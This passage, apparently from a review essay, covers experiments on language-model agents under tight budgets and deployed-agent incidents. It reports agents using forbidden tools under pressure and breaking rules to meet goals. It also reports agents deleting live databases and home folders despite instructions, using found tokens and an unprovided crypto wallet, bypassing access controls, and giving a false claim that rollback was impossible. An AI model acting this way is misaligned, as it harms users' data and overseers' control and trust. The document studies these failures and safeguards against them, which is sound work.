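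In October 2026, the Italian health newspaper Quotidiano Sanità reported in *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* that starting vasopressin earlier did not improve survival or recovery in a trial of 3,959 patients. Peltan and colleagues had expected about 2,050 patients to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33.0% to 27.6%. If OVISS's 19% reduction in the odds of death applied to these patients, deaths would have fallen from 33% to about 28.5%. With nearly twice the planned number of patients, the trial had a good chance of detecting that fall.

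The trial compared two fixed thresholds rather than testing the OVISS policy itself, and a policy that chose the right moment for each patient might do better than either. But several sets of records had appeared to support the simpler conclusion that doctors should generally start vasopressin earlier, and the trial's result is evidence against that.

Another trial, ARISE FLUIDS, bears on the AI Clinician's general tendency to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor. Researchers randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients to less fluid with early vasopressors or more fluid with later vasopressors (*To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, from the medical blog St Emlyn's). A clinician commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal noted that mortality was higher in the early-vasopressor group, although the difference was not statistically significant. This trial did not test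 an individualised policy either.

### Harm to later patients

Training these policies harmed no patients, because doctors had already treated everyone in the records. An error in a policy could still affect many people once the policy is used on patients. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the OVISS researchers plan to use their model in clinical settings and then expand it nationally.

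Suppose hospitals adopt a policy for 100,000 patients with septic shock based on old records, and it raises the death rate by 5 percentage points. It would cause 5,000 extra deaths, which hospitals might not notice because so many of these patients die anyway. A randomised trial that used the policy on 2,000 patients and normal care on another 2,000 would cause about 100 extra deaths and probably detect the problem. In the introduction's sum, those 100 deaths are the harm of learning and the 5,000 the harm in use.

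If the policy raised the death rate by only 1 percentage point, the same trial would probably miss the increase, and adoption would still cause 1,000 extra deaths. To detect an increase that small, hospitals would have to keep comparing the policy with normal care after adopting it, preferably by continuing to assign patients at random.

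## Experiments on language-model agents with few checks or little time

Researchers can set a language-model agent's budget directly and give it the same task hundreds of times, which no hospital or power station would allow. In each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and makes a tool call, which requests an action such as opening a file or searching a database. Software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before deciding what to do next. A budget may cap turns, checks or time.

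### Two checks for six memories

In the main experiment of *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (August 2026), an agent manages growth at a fictional software company. It inherits six one-line memories from earlier sessions and may open the records behind two of them.

According to one memory, an earlier discount attracted many customers but too few of them renewed, so the company should not repeat it. In half of the episodes, this was still the company's view. In the other half, the company had later analyzed the fall in renewals, traced it to a data error, and approved discounts as a response to competitors. The memory was the same in both cases, so an agent could learn about the change only by opening the record, which had the later analysis attached.

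On day 76 of the story, the agent chose its two checks and named which of five actions it favoured. On day 79, a competitor cut its prices again, which made a discount much more tempting. The agent then had to decide without further checks. A decision counted as correct if it agreed with the current record.

Across six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, agents chose to open the discount record in 181 of 900 episodes, or 20.1%. Picking two records at random would have included it a third of the time. In the 150 episodes where the memory was out of date and agents received the records they had chosen, they followed the old memory 116 times, or 77.3%. All 32 agents that had opened the discount record, which contained the correction, decided correctly, compared with 2 of the 118 that had not.

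The experimenter then replaced one of each agent's two chosen records with the discount record. Correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150 without more checks. This shows how much choosing checks better could help, but the method is not practical because the experimenter knew in advance which memory mattered.

A later run tested whether receiving any unrequested record would have the same effect. Agents made 24 correct decisions out of 150 when they chose their own records, 35 when the experimenter inserted an irrelevant record, and 145 when the experimenter inserted the discount record. Ten other models also improved, from 92 to 247 correct decisions out of 250.

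Individual models differed greatly. In the main experiment, in episodes where the model controlled both checks, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never chose the outdated memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 76% of the time. But in a second scenario, about a supplier whose delivery problems had ended, Haiku chose the outdated memory every time. A model's behaviour on one task is therefore a poor guide to what it will check on another.

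Agents may have ignored the discount record because they had no plans to offer a discount. None of the agents with the outdated memory favoured one on day 76. When the experimenter replaced the memory's warning with neutral facts, agents chose to check the record 66.9% of the time. The study does not establish why, but the result suggests that a firm prohibition can discourage agents from checking whether it still applies.

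### More checks and better-chosen checks

A separate experiment used the same six memories and varied the number of checks.

| Checks allowed | Agents that chose the discount record | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

Allowing agents four checks instead of two made them about five times as likely to choose the critical record. Redirecting one check to that record raised the share of correct decisions by 76.7 percentage points when agents had two checks, but by only 10.7 points when they had four, because most agents with four checks had already chosen the record themselves.

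Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on how often memories go out of date. When the discount memory was outdated, agents missed its record 83.3% of the time with two checks and 12.0% with four. If 1% of such memories were outdated in real use, two more checks would prevent about 7 wrong decisions per 1,000. The experiments don't measure how often this happens in real use, because the experimenter made the memory outdated on purpose.

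A simple instruction helped agents make better use of a small number of checks. In a version with three prohibitions, one of them outdated, the experimenter told agents to prefer checking memories that limit an action they were considering. With two checks, they checked the outdated memory 99.7% of the time, and correct decisions rose from 16 to 150 out of 150. With one check, they checked it 43.7% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from choosing among the three prohibitions at random. Telling agents to check their oldest memories made no difference, and showing them the date of each memory's latest record had no detectable effect.

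The instruction worked so well partly because the outdated prohibition concerned the most tempting action. If the outdated memory had concerned something else, the same rule could have used up both checks on prohibitions that were still valid.

The agents in these experiments erred mainly by being too cautious. The outdated memory was a restriction, so an agent that followed it missed a useful option but did nothing reckless. Similarly, the cautious rule in the section on little data rejects a good action because the only evidence about that action is poor.

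The same budget can also lead agents to break rules. In some episodes the company still prohibited discounts, but the memory no longer mentioned this. Of 150 agents that chose their own checks, 52 did not open the discount record, and 32 agents offered a discount. When the experimenter supplied the record, none of another 150 agents offered one. A shortage of checks therefore leads to missed opportunities or to rule-breaking, depending on which way the agent's prior is wrong.

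### Training for long tasks and then cutting the turns

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* limits what an agent can find out. A limit on turns also restricts an agent's chances to correct mistakes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, the November 2026 study mentioned in the introduction, compared small open models before and after reinforcement learning.

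The four tasks were crossing an icy grid, writing code, calling software functions and querying a database. The full limits ranged from 10 turns for code and databases to 70 for the grid. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, solved in at least one of eight attempts. "Standard" training always allowed the full number of turns, while "varied" training set a random limit between 10% and 100% of that number.

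| Task | Turns allowed | Before training | Standard training | Varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy grid | Quarter | 34.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| Icy grid | Full | 58.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| Code | Quarter | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| Code | Full | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| Function calls | Quarter | 4.8 | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| Function calls | Full | 37.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| Database queries | Quarter | 29.8 | 27.0 | 33.1 |
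| Database queries | Full | 40.8 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

Standard training helped on all four tasks when the model had the full number of turns, but left it worse than before on all of them when it had a quarter as many. Both versions of the model faced the same limit, so the fact that some tasks are impossible in so few turns can't explain why the trained one did worse. The reversal also depends on the training algorithm. The table shows results for GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and rewards the more successful ones. With two other algorithms, training still helped on the icy grid at a quarter of the turns, but it hurt performance on code.

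To find the cause, the researchers placed the original and trained versions of a smaller model in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained version did better in only 42.8% of situations on the grid and 46.8% in coding. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison, those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. Training had improved the model's ability to recover from errors more than its ability to avoid them.

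An agent that relies on correcting its mistakes is a poor choice when it has few turns, and a worse one when its actions can't be undone. A wrong line of code takes one turn to fix, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. The experiments show that a high success rate with plenty of turns is weak evidence of the quality of each action. They measured only success, so they don't show that the trained models would do more harm.

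Training with varied turn limits removed most of the problem. Averaged over both model sizes, all four tasks and the three algorithms, it raised success by about 7.5 points at a quarter of the turns and by about 1.3 points at the full limit. During this training the model could also see how many turns remained. In Kwon and colleagues' grid experiments, systems trained on varied cost allowances likewise did less harm than those trained only on full ones. Some of the damage from a tight budget therefore occurs because the training budget differs from the budget in use, and designers can fix that without allowing more live trials.

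### Agents that misjudge what they need

To plan a task, an agent needs an accurate estimate of how much of its budget the task will take. If an agent has eight calls left and estimates that a database transfer will take six, it will start the transfer. If the transfer takes ten, the agent will run out of calls partway through and may leave the database in a worse state than before.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents make such estimates. They recorded each agent working on a task without enforcing a budget. Then they replayed the recording up to each turn and asked the same model how much more the task would require. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Using a recording kept the resources used for estimating separate from those used for the task.

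The test covered five models available in spring 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to solve box-pushing puzzles, run web-style searches, repair software and manage a simulated warehouse. In the first three tasks, the budget limited how much text the agent could write or how many turns it could take. The warehouse task had limits on money, weeks and storage space.

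In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. Even the best combination, Gemini on the warehouse task, gave a range that contained the true figure only about half the time. The models that completed the most tasks did not reliably give the best estimates. On searches, for example, Opus succeeded most often, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was better at estimating what it still needed.

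The agents were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, after using 60% of the budget, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when an agent has little of its budget left to undo its work or try a safer method.

The warnings were still useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that automatically stopping each run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would save between 28% and 64% of the text generated in failed runs and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant gave the largest saving, but it also wrongly declared the task impossible at 6.6% of the points it judged in successful runs. Opus gave the smallest saving and had a false alarm rate of 2.2%.

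The original runs had no enforced budget, so the experiment measures how well agents estimate, not how they act when resources are scarce. An agent that estimates badly might still act carefully when its calls run low. One that estimates well might ignore the result, as the agents in the introduction did when they saw their remaining budget and exceeded it.

### Reasoning instead of looking

Agents sometimes don't use all the interactions available to them. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, February 2025), an early study of this on older models, analysed 4,018 trajectories, or complete records of agents trying to repair software. A language model scored each trajectory on how much the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback from the software. Trajectories scored high when the agent planned at length without acting, issued several actions without waiting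 for results, or gave up because it predicted failure without testing the prediction.

Agents with higher scores solved fewer problems. This fits the view that a system that relies on its assumptions makes mistakes that real-world feedback would have corrected. But the correlation does not show that a shortage of trials caused the failures. The agents could have run more tests but didn't, and the researchers did not assign them different interaction budgets. Hard problems may also lead to both longer reasoning and more failures. The experiments that compared two checks with four, or a quarter of the turns with all of them, are better evidence about scarcity because researchers changed the budget while keeping the tasks the same.

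### When the safe tool fails

In the experiments described so far, agents made errors because they lacked information or planned poorly. Tight limits on checks or time might also lead an agent to knowingly break a rule to finish its task, much as a gambler who needs a large sum quickly has reason to bet boldly. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) provides a large set of tests for this behaviour.

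The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the control of AI systems. Each gives an agent a job, a task and two tools, either of which would complete the task. One tool is safe, while the other is dangerous and against the rules. The agent's instructions name the dangerous tool and describe the harm it would cause. All the tools are stand-ins, so nothing dangerous happens if the agent uses one.

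Every valid call to the safe tool returns an error message, and the agent learns that the underlying system is at fault, not its request. Meanwhile, the agent receives a series of 12 increasingly urgent messages. Sehwag and colleagues wrote six versions of the series for each scenario, which gives 5,874 tests. In the version about time, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. In the version about resources, the agent's computing power and memory run down, and it is eventually told that it has one tool call left. The other versions concern money, influence, threats to the agent's own operation and weak supervision.

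An agent has up to 12 turns before the first message and 12 more after each message, or 156 in total. Its score is the percentage of scenarios in which it ever uses the dangerous tool. The table gives results for 5 of the 12 models and the average for all 12. In the last column, the dangerous tool has a harmless-sounding name, but the agent still receives the warning about it.

| Model | No pressure messages | Pressure messages | Pressure messages and harmless name |
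|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

All six kinds of pressure, including time and resource pressure, raised the use of the dangerous tool. Scores varied by a similar amount within each kind, although the typical score differed between kinds. The agents generally knew the rule. When Sehwag and colleagues asked whether they were allowed to use the dangerous tool, the models said no in more than 99% of scenarios. An additional check of the rules would therefore have given them no new information, whereas the agents with outdated memories nearly always decided correctly once they saw the current record.

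These results are hard to apply to ordinary work because they show what agents do after the safe tool fails, but not how often it fails in practice. If it failed in 1% of real tasks and agents then used the dangerous tool at the benchmark's average rate of 46.9%, they would use it in about 0.5% of all tasks. That could still be far too often for a tool that can do serious harm.

Another problem with comparing the first two columns is that the agents under pressure received more urgent messages but also had up to 13 times as many turns in which to use the dangerous tool. If an agent had a 5% chance of using the tool in each block of 12 turns, whatever the messages contained, its chance of using it at least once over 13 blocks would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The extra turns alone could therefore produce a rise as large as the one in the table.

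Some evidence suggests that the messages themselves mattered. For GPT-4o and one of the smaller models, more than 90% of the dangerous calls came immediately after a new message. But an agent that gave up also received a new message and had to start again, so many of its decisions came at those moments anyway. Replacing the urgent messages with neutral reminders to continue would help separate the effect of pressure from the effect of repeated requests.

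The benchmark also mostly described scarcity without enforcing it. An agent could read that it had one call left, but the software would accept more. The benchmark therefore tests how agents respond to claims about deadlines and resources. A real cap would have ended the run earlier and removed some opportunities for misuse. But a single limit on all turns reduces both harmless fact-checking, which can prevent errors, and retries of blocked tasks, which give an agent more chances to break the rules.

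### Rules that block the goal

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, created pressure mainly through the task. They adapted existing tests of travel planning, web use and software tools, and added a medical scenario. In one travel task, an agent had to get someone to Tokyo by 9 a.m. under a rule against flying. After several searches, it found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late and booked a flight "as an exception", citing the urgency. In a version without the urgent wording, the agent explained that no permitted route would arrive on time.

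The researchers used another language model to check each step against the rules. Their adherence score is the average share of applicable rules that an agent followed at each step. Goal success counts tasks that the agent completed by any means, plus justified refusals when the task was impossible.

| Model | Adherence, low pressure | Adherence, high pressure | Goal success, low pressure | Goal success, high pressure |
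|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 | 0.131 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.122 | 0.116 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.663 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.609 | 0.690 |

Every model followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success. GPT-4o's results fit that explanation, since it completed more tasks while breaking more rules. Gemini's adherence fell further, but its success fell too. Success declined in three of the five models, which suggests that pressure also made the tasks harder or the agents less competent.

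The high-pressure tasks combined urgency with rules that obstructed the goal, so the drop in adherence does not measure the effect of a shorter deadline alone. The models, like those in Sehwag and colleagues' benchmark, are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may respond differently, and models of the same period vary so widely that it is unsafe to assume either that the problem has gone or that it persists at the same rate.

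Larger budgets may also make agents perform worse. In a preliminary experiment, Jiang and Tang extended travel-planning runs from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50, without adding urgent messages or human corrections, and agents satisfied fewer of the requirements. Unreliable tools, which forced agents to retry, had a similar effect. More interaction gave agents more information, but also more to keep track of and more opportunities to drift from their instructions.

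Reminding agents of the rules did not reliably help. Under high pressure, repeated reminders raised Qwen3-32B's adherence from 0.328 to 0.409 but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.545 to 0.511. Asking GPT-4o to review its own plan also lowered its adherence, to 0.529. Separating the part of the system that makes the plan from the urgent messages and tool failures worked better, raising adherence under high pressure from 0.468 to 0.558 for Gemini and from 0.545 to 0.561 for GPT-4o. Both agents still followed fewer rules than they had under low pressure.

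### Permission to stop

An agent under pressure can also decline to finish. In theory, an agent that gets credit for an honest failure has much less reason to gamble, and asking a person for help can prevent mistakes that the agent cannot correct. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents stop when given the chance.

The researchers ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The requests were well-meant but left out important details. In one example from the study, a user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. An agent with ordinary instructions sends the money to the first address, and nobody can reverse the transfer.

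Bonagiri and colleagues compared those ordinary instructions with two alternatives. One told agents they could stop whenever they wanted. The other required them to stop if no available action was clearly safe, or if they needed more information to act safely and had no safe way to get it. With the second alternative, the agent in the Bitcoin example asks the user which address to use.

A language model scored every run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling agents they could stop raised the average safety score by 0.17. Requiring them to stop in risky situations raised it by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03. Results differed greatly between models.

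| Model | Tasks stopped | Safety: ordinary instructions | Safety: required to stop | Helpfulness: ordinary instructions | Helpfulness: required to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o became much safer but lost 0.31 points of helpfulness, about a quarter of its original score. Llama 3.1 8B never stopped, so the instruction did not make it safer. Claude 4 Sonnet stopped on nearly three-quarters of the tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly stopped on tasks they would have handled badly anyway. Most models had started with a helpfulness score of about 1 or less, so their scores had little room to fall.

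The instruction could reduce agents' usefulness more in everyday use. The researchers chose a test in which every task contained a hidden danger, and they set the simulator to make trouble likely. An agent that stopped on 72% of ordinary, unambiguous requests would be nearly useless, and its users might remove the instruction. A language model scored the simulated events, and the agents had no limit on time or number of steps. The experiment therefore supports giving agents the option to stop in risky situations, but it does not show that they would use it with one call left and an urgent goal.

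The pressure experiments give some reason to doubt that stopping prevents harm. GPT-4o gave up at 52% of the pressure levels in Sehwag and colleagues' benchmark, the highest rate of any model, but still used the dangerous tool in 46% of scenarios. Each time it gave up, the software sent it a more urgent message and asked it to continue. Stopping can protect people only if the surrounding system accepts the agent's decision and passes the task to a person, instead of repeating the request until the agent complies.

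## Deployed agents: single irreversible actions and large numbers of actions

The bank accounts and medical records in those experiments were simulated. Deployed agents have destroyed real data, and some of the people involved have published detailed descriptions of what happened.

### Three cases of lost data

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the live database, including records of more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work.

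The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also covers database changes. The agent could have checked its claim by reading the documentation. Lemkin found that the rollback worked, according to posts reproduced by LatestLY. If he had believed the agent, the mistake might have become permanent.

The freeze in effect limited the agent to zero changes, but only the agent's instructions enforced it. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which protects live data even if an agent ignores its instructions.

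Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes an incident on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a company Crane founded that makes booking software for car-rental firms. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a mismatched login credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file and sent one delete command to the hosting company, Railway. The command wiped the live database in nine seconds.

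When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It said it had not checked whether the environments shared the volume and had not read Railway's documentation. Either check would have been harmless. A model can give a plausible but inaccurate explanation of a mistake, so the agent's account is better evidence of which checks it skipped than of why it skipped them.

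The agent's rules prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested, but no external limit enforced them. Railway's API did not require confirmation or limit the rate of deletions, though a rate limit would not have stopped a command issued only once.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway later recovered all the data. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane had spent a Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails while customers arrived to collect cars.

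Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface deleted volumes immediately. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that the interface now has the same delay, so the same mistake by an agent would now be reversible. Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends partly on the system that carries it out.

In July 2026, developers complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three such reports, including one from a developer who recovered the data from backups. Willison (2026) quotes an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The model would try to point $HOME, the setting that tells programs where a user's personal files are, at a temporary folder and then delete the real home folder by mistake. Displaying the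 folder's location first would have been a harmless check. Sottiaux found that this happened most often when users had given the agent full access and were running it without a sandbox, which limits the files it can change.

Nobody reran these incidents with more checks or fewer permitted actions, so they don't show what a different budget would have done. An enforced ban on deletions would have blocked the PocketOS command, but the agent might then have tried something else. Allowing it more checks might not have led it to read the documentation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools. With these, researchers could rebuild an incident in a copy of the system and run it many times under different limits, much as the stale-memory study did with its fictional company.

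### From a small rate to a count

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

These figures are estimates. Claude assigned the labels, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Some of the actions may also have been simulations. The sample covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and it gives more weight to agents that make many calls.

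A rate of 0.8% can still produce many irreversible actions. If a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, 80 of them are irreversible at Anthropic's rate. Anthropic did not measure how many of the irreversible actions were wrong, but assuming one in 1,000 is a serious mistake, the company would have about 29 serious mistakes a year. A million companies of this size would have 29 million.

In the introduction's sum, these mistakes count as harm in use. An undo period can reduce the total even if the model doesn't improve. If it covered half of the irreversible actions, the company would have about 14 or 15 permanent mistakes a year instead of 29.

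People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's coding tool, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting can stop an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it offers little protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

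### Incident lists without a denominator

OpenAI publishes a list of cases in which its agents took unauthorised actions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

The rate can't be calculated from the list because it omits the number of runs in which a similar incident could have happened. Nineteen incidents in 190,000 runs would be one in 10,000, while 19 in 190 million would be one in 10 million. The same problem affects OpenAI's statement, reported by The Decoder, that the file deletions were extremely rare. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had reported that the model went beyond users' intentions more often than its predecessor, though "absolute rates remain low". With enough users, a low rate can still mean many deleted files.

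Dividing by the number of runs would not be enough if the list of incidents is incomplete. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes a case that OpenAI chose not to disclose because it resembled others already on record. Its agents had taken over a German wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. The count also depends heavily on the unit used, since this case could count as one incident or as thousands of unauthorised actions.

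Lists of incidents also depend on which companies publish details. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the independent evaluator METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents, of which 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts do not show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's.

OpenAI's internal monitoring provides a better count. According to IT Brief UK, it raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of coding runs, and many of the alerts came during deliberate tests. If there were 20 million runs, that would be one alert per 20,000. This rate doesn't measure harm, because it includes alerts from tests and the monitor may have missed other cases.

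Some of OpenAI's incidents do not seem to have been caused by too little information. In one test, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. In its written reasoning, it considered whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Like the agents that used a forbidden tool in the pressure experiments, it had already recognised the problem, so asking a person might have helped more than another search.

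### Dry runs, copies and checks before execution

Developers can replace some live trials with dry runs, in which a program lists what a command would do without doing it. For example, it might list every file that a command would delete. A dry run helps only if a person or other software reads the list and the system doesn't change before the real command runs.

A staging copy lets an agent carry out the whole action on a system that no customer uses. The PocketOS agent was already working on such a copy, but the token it found also gave access to the live system. A copy therefore protects the live system only if the agent cannot reach that system. Railway also offers "staged changes", which collect an agent's proposed changes and show a person what will be different before any take effect.

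Software can also check an action just before it runs. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested such a checker on 9,930 shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system), of which 1,986 were valid. The checker tested whether each command had correct syntax, named an installed program and used options listed in the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

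All the false alarms came from checking options, because the software sometimes missed valid options in the help text. The syntax and program checks raised none, but without the option check they caught only half of the errors. Althoubi suggests letting these two checks block a command and using doubtful options only to trigger a warning.

Most commands in ordinary use are probably valid, so most of the full checker's alarms could be false. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 commands are invalid. The full checker would catch about 19 of them and raise about 98 false alarms, so about five out of six alarms would be wrong. The two exact checks would catch about ten, with no false alarms. A false alarm usually just makes an agent try once more, but frequent false alarms could lead users to turn the checker off.

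Althoubi also tested 640 edits to Python files. If an agent decides to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, and somebody adds a line near the top before the agent sends the edit, the edit overwrites the wrong lines without an error message. Althoubi calls this a silent failure. An edit that quotes the text it will replace can fail safely, because the software rejects it if that text is no longer there. The table shows the results after the files' line positions or indentation changed.

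| How the edit finds its place | Applied correctly | Applied wrongly with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Approximately matching text | 97.7% | 2.3% |

After a shift of one line, line-numbered edits corrupted 99.1% of files. Approximate matching worked well for single edits, but its silent failure rate rose to 39.3% when an edit changed more than one place. Althoubi's own method accepts an approximate match only if it is very close and clearly better than the next-best one. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but applied only about half of the single edits to changed files.

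When an agent quotes the text it wants to change, the edit includes a check of the file's current contents. An agent that uses line numbers relies on what the file looked like earlier, much as the agents with outdated memories relied on old company policies.

Althoubi created the errors artificially, so the rates do not measure how often real agents make them. The checker also tests only whether a command can run as written, and a valid command can still do the wrong thing. The PocketOS deletion was a valid request to a real service, and a command to delete a home folder is also valid. Preventing those mistakes requires checking what a command will affect.

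### Limiting actions without limiting looks

A single cap on tool calls counts reading a page of documentation and deleting a database as one call each. If an agent has one call left and a deletion would finish its task, it cannot check the deletion first and still finish. The cap limits how many deletions the agent can make, but it also gives the agent a reason to delete without checking.

Separate limits avoid this problem. Designers could allow hundreds of read-only calls and require a person's approval for each irreversible action. At Anthropic's rate, a person would review about eight calls in every 1,000. Anthropic advises against requiring approval for every action, because this slows people down without necessarily making agents safer. Abdelwahab describes a similar aim for Railway's products: "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

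This depends on software that can recognise a consequential action. A request named "volumeDelete" is easy to recognise, but a long script that deletes a folder through a setting such as $HOME is harder.

Agents can also do harm by reading. The PocketOS agent searched through files and found the token it then used for its deletion. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents requested one Vanderbilt University web page tens of thousands of times, which put their queries and a user's access key into a public log. In another case on OpenAI's list, a model bypassed a government website's access controls to download 24 years of data on hospital beds. Even agents that are allowed to read a lot therefore need limits on which files and sites they can open and how often.

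OpenAI has since blocked its models from using the live internet during training and evaluation. This prevents harmless browsing as well as harmful actions, and it means the models first access live websites when people are already using them.
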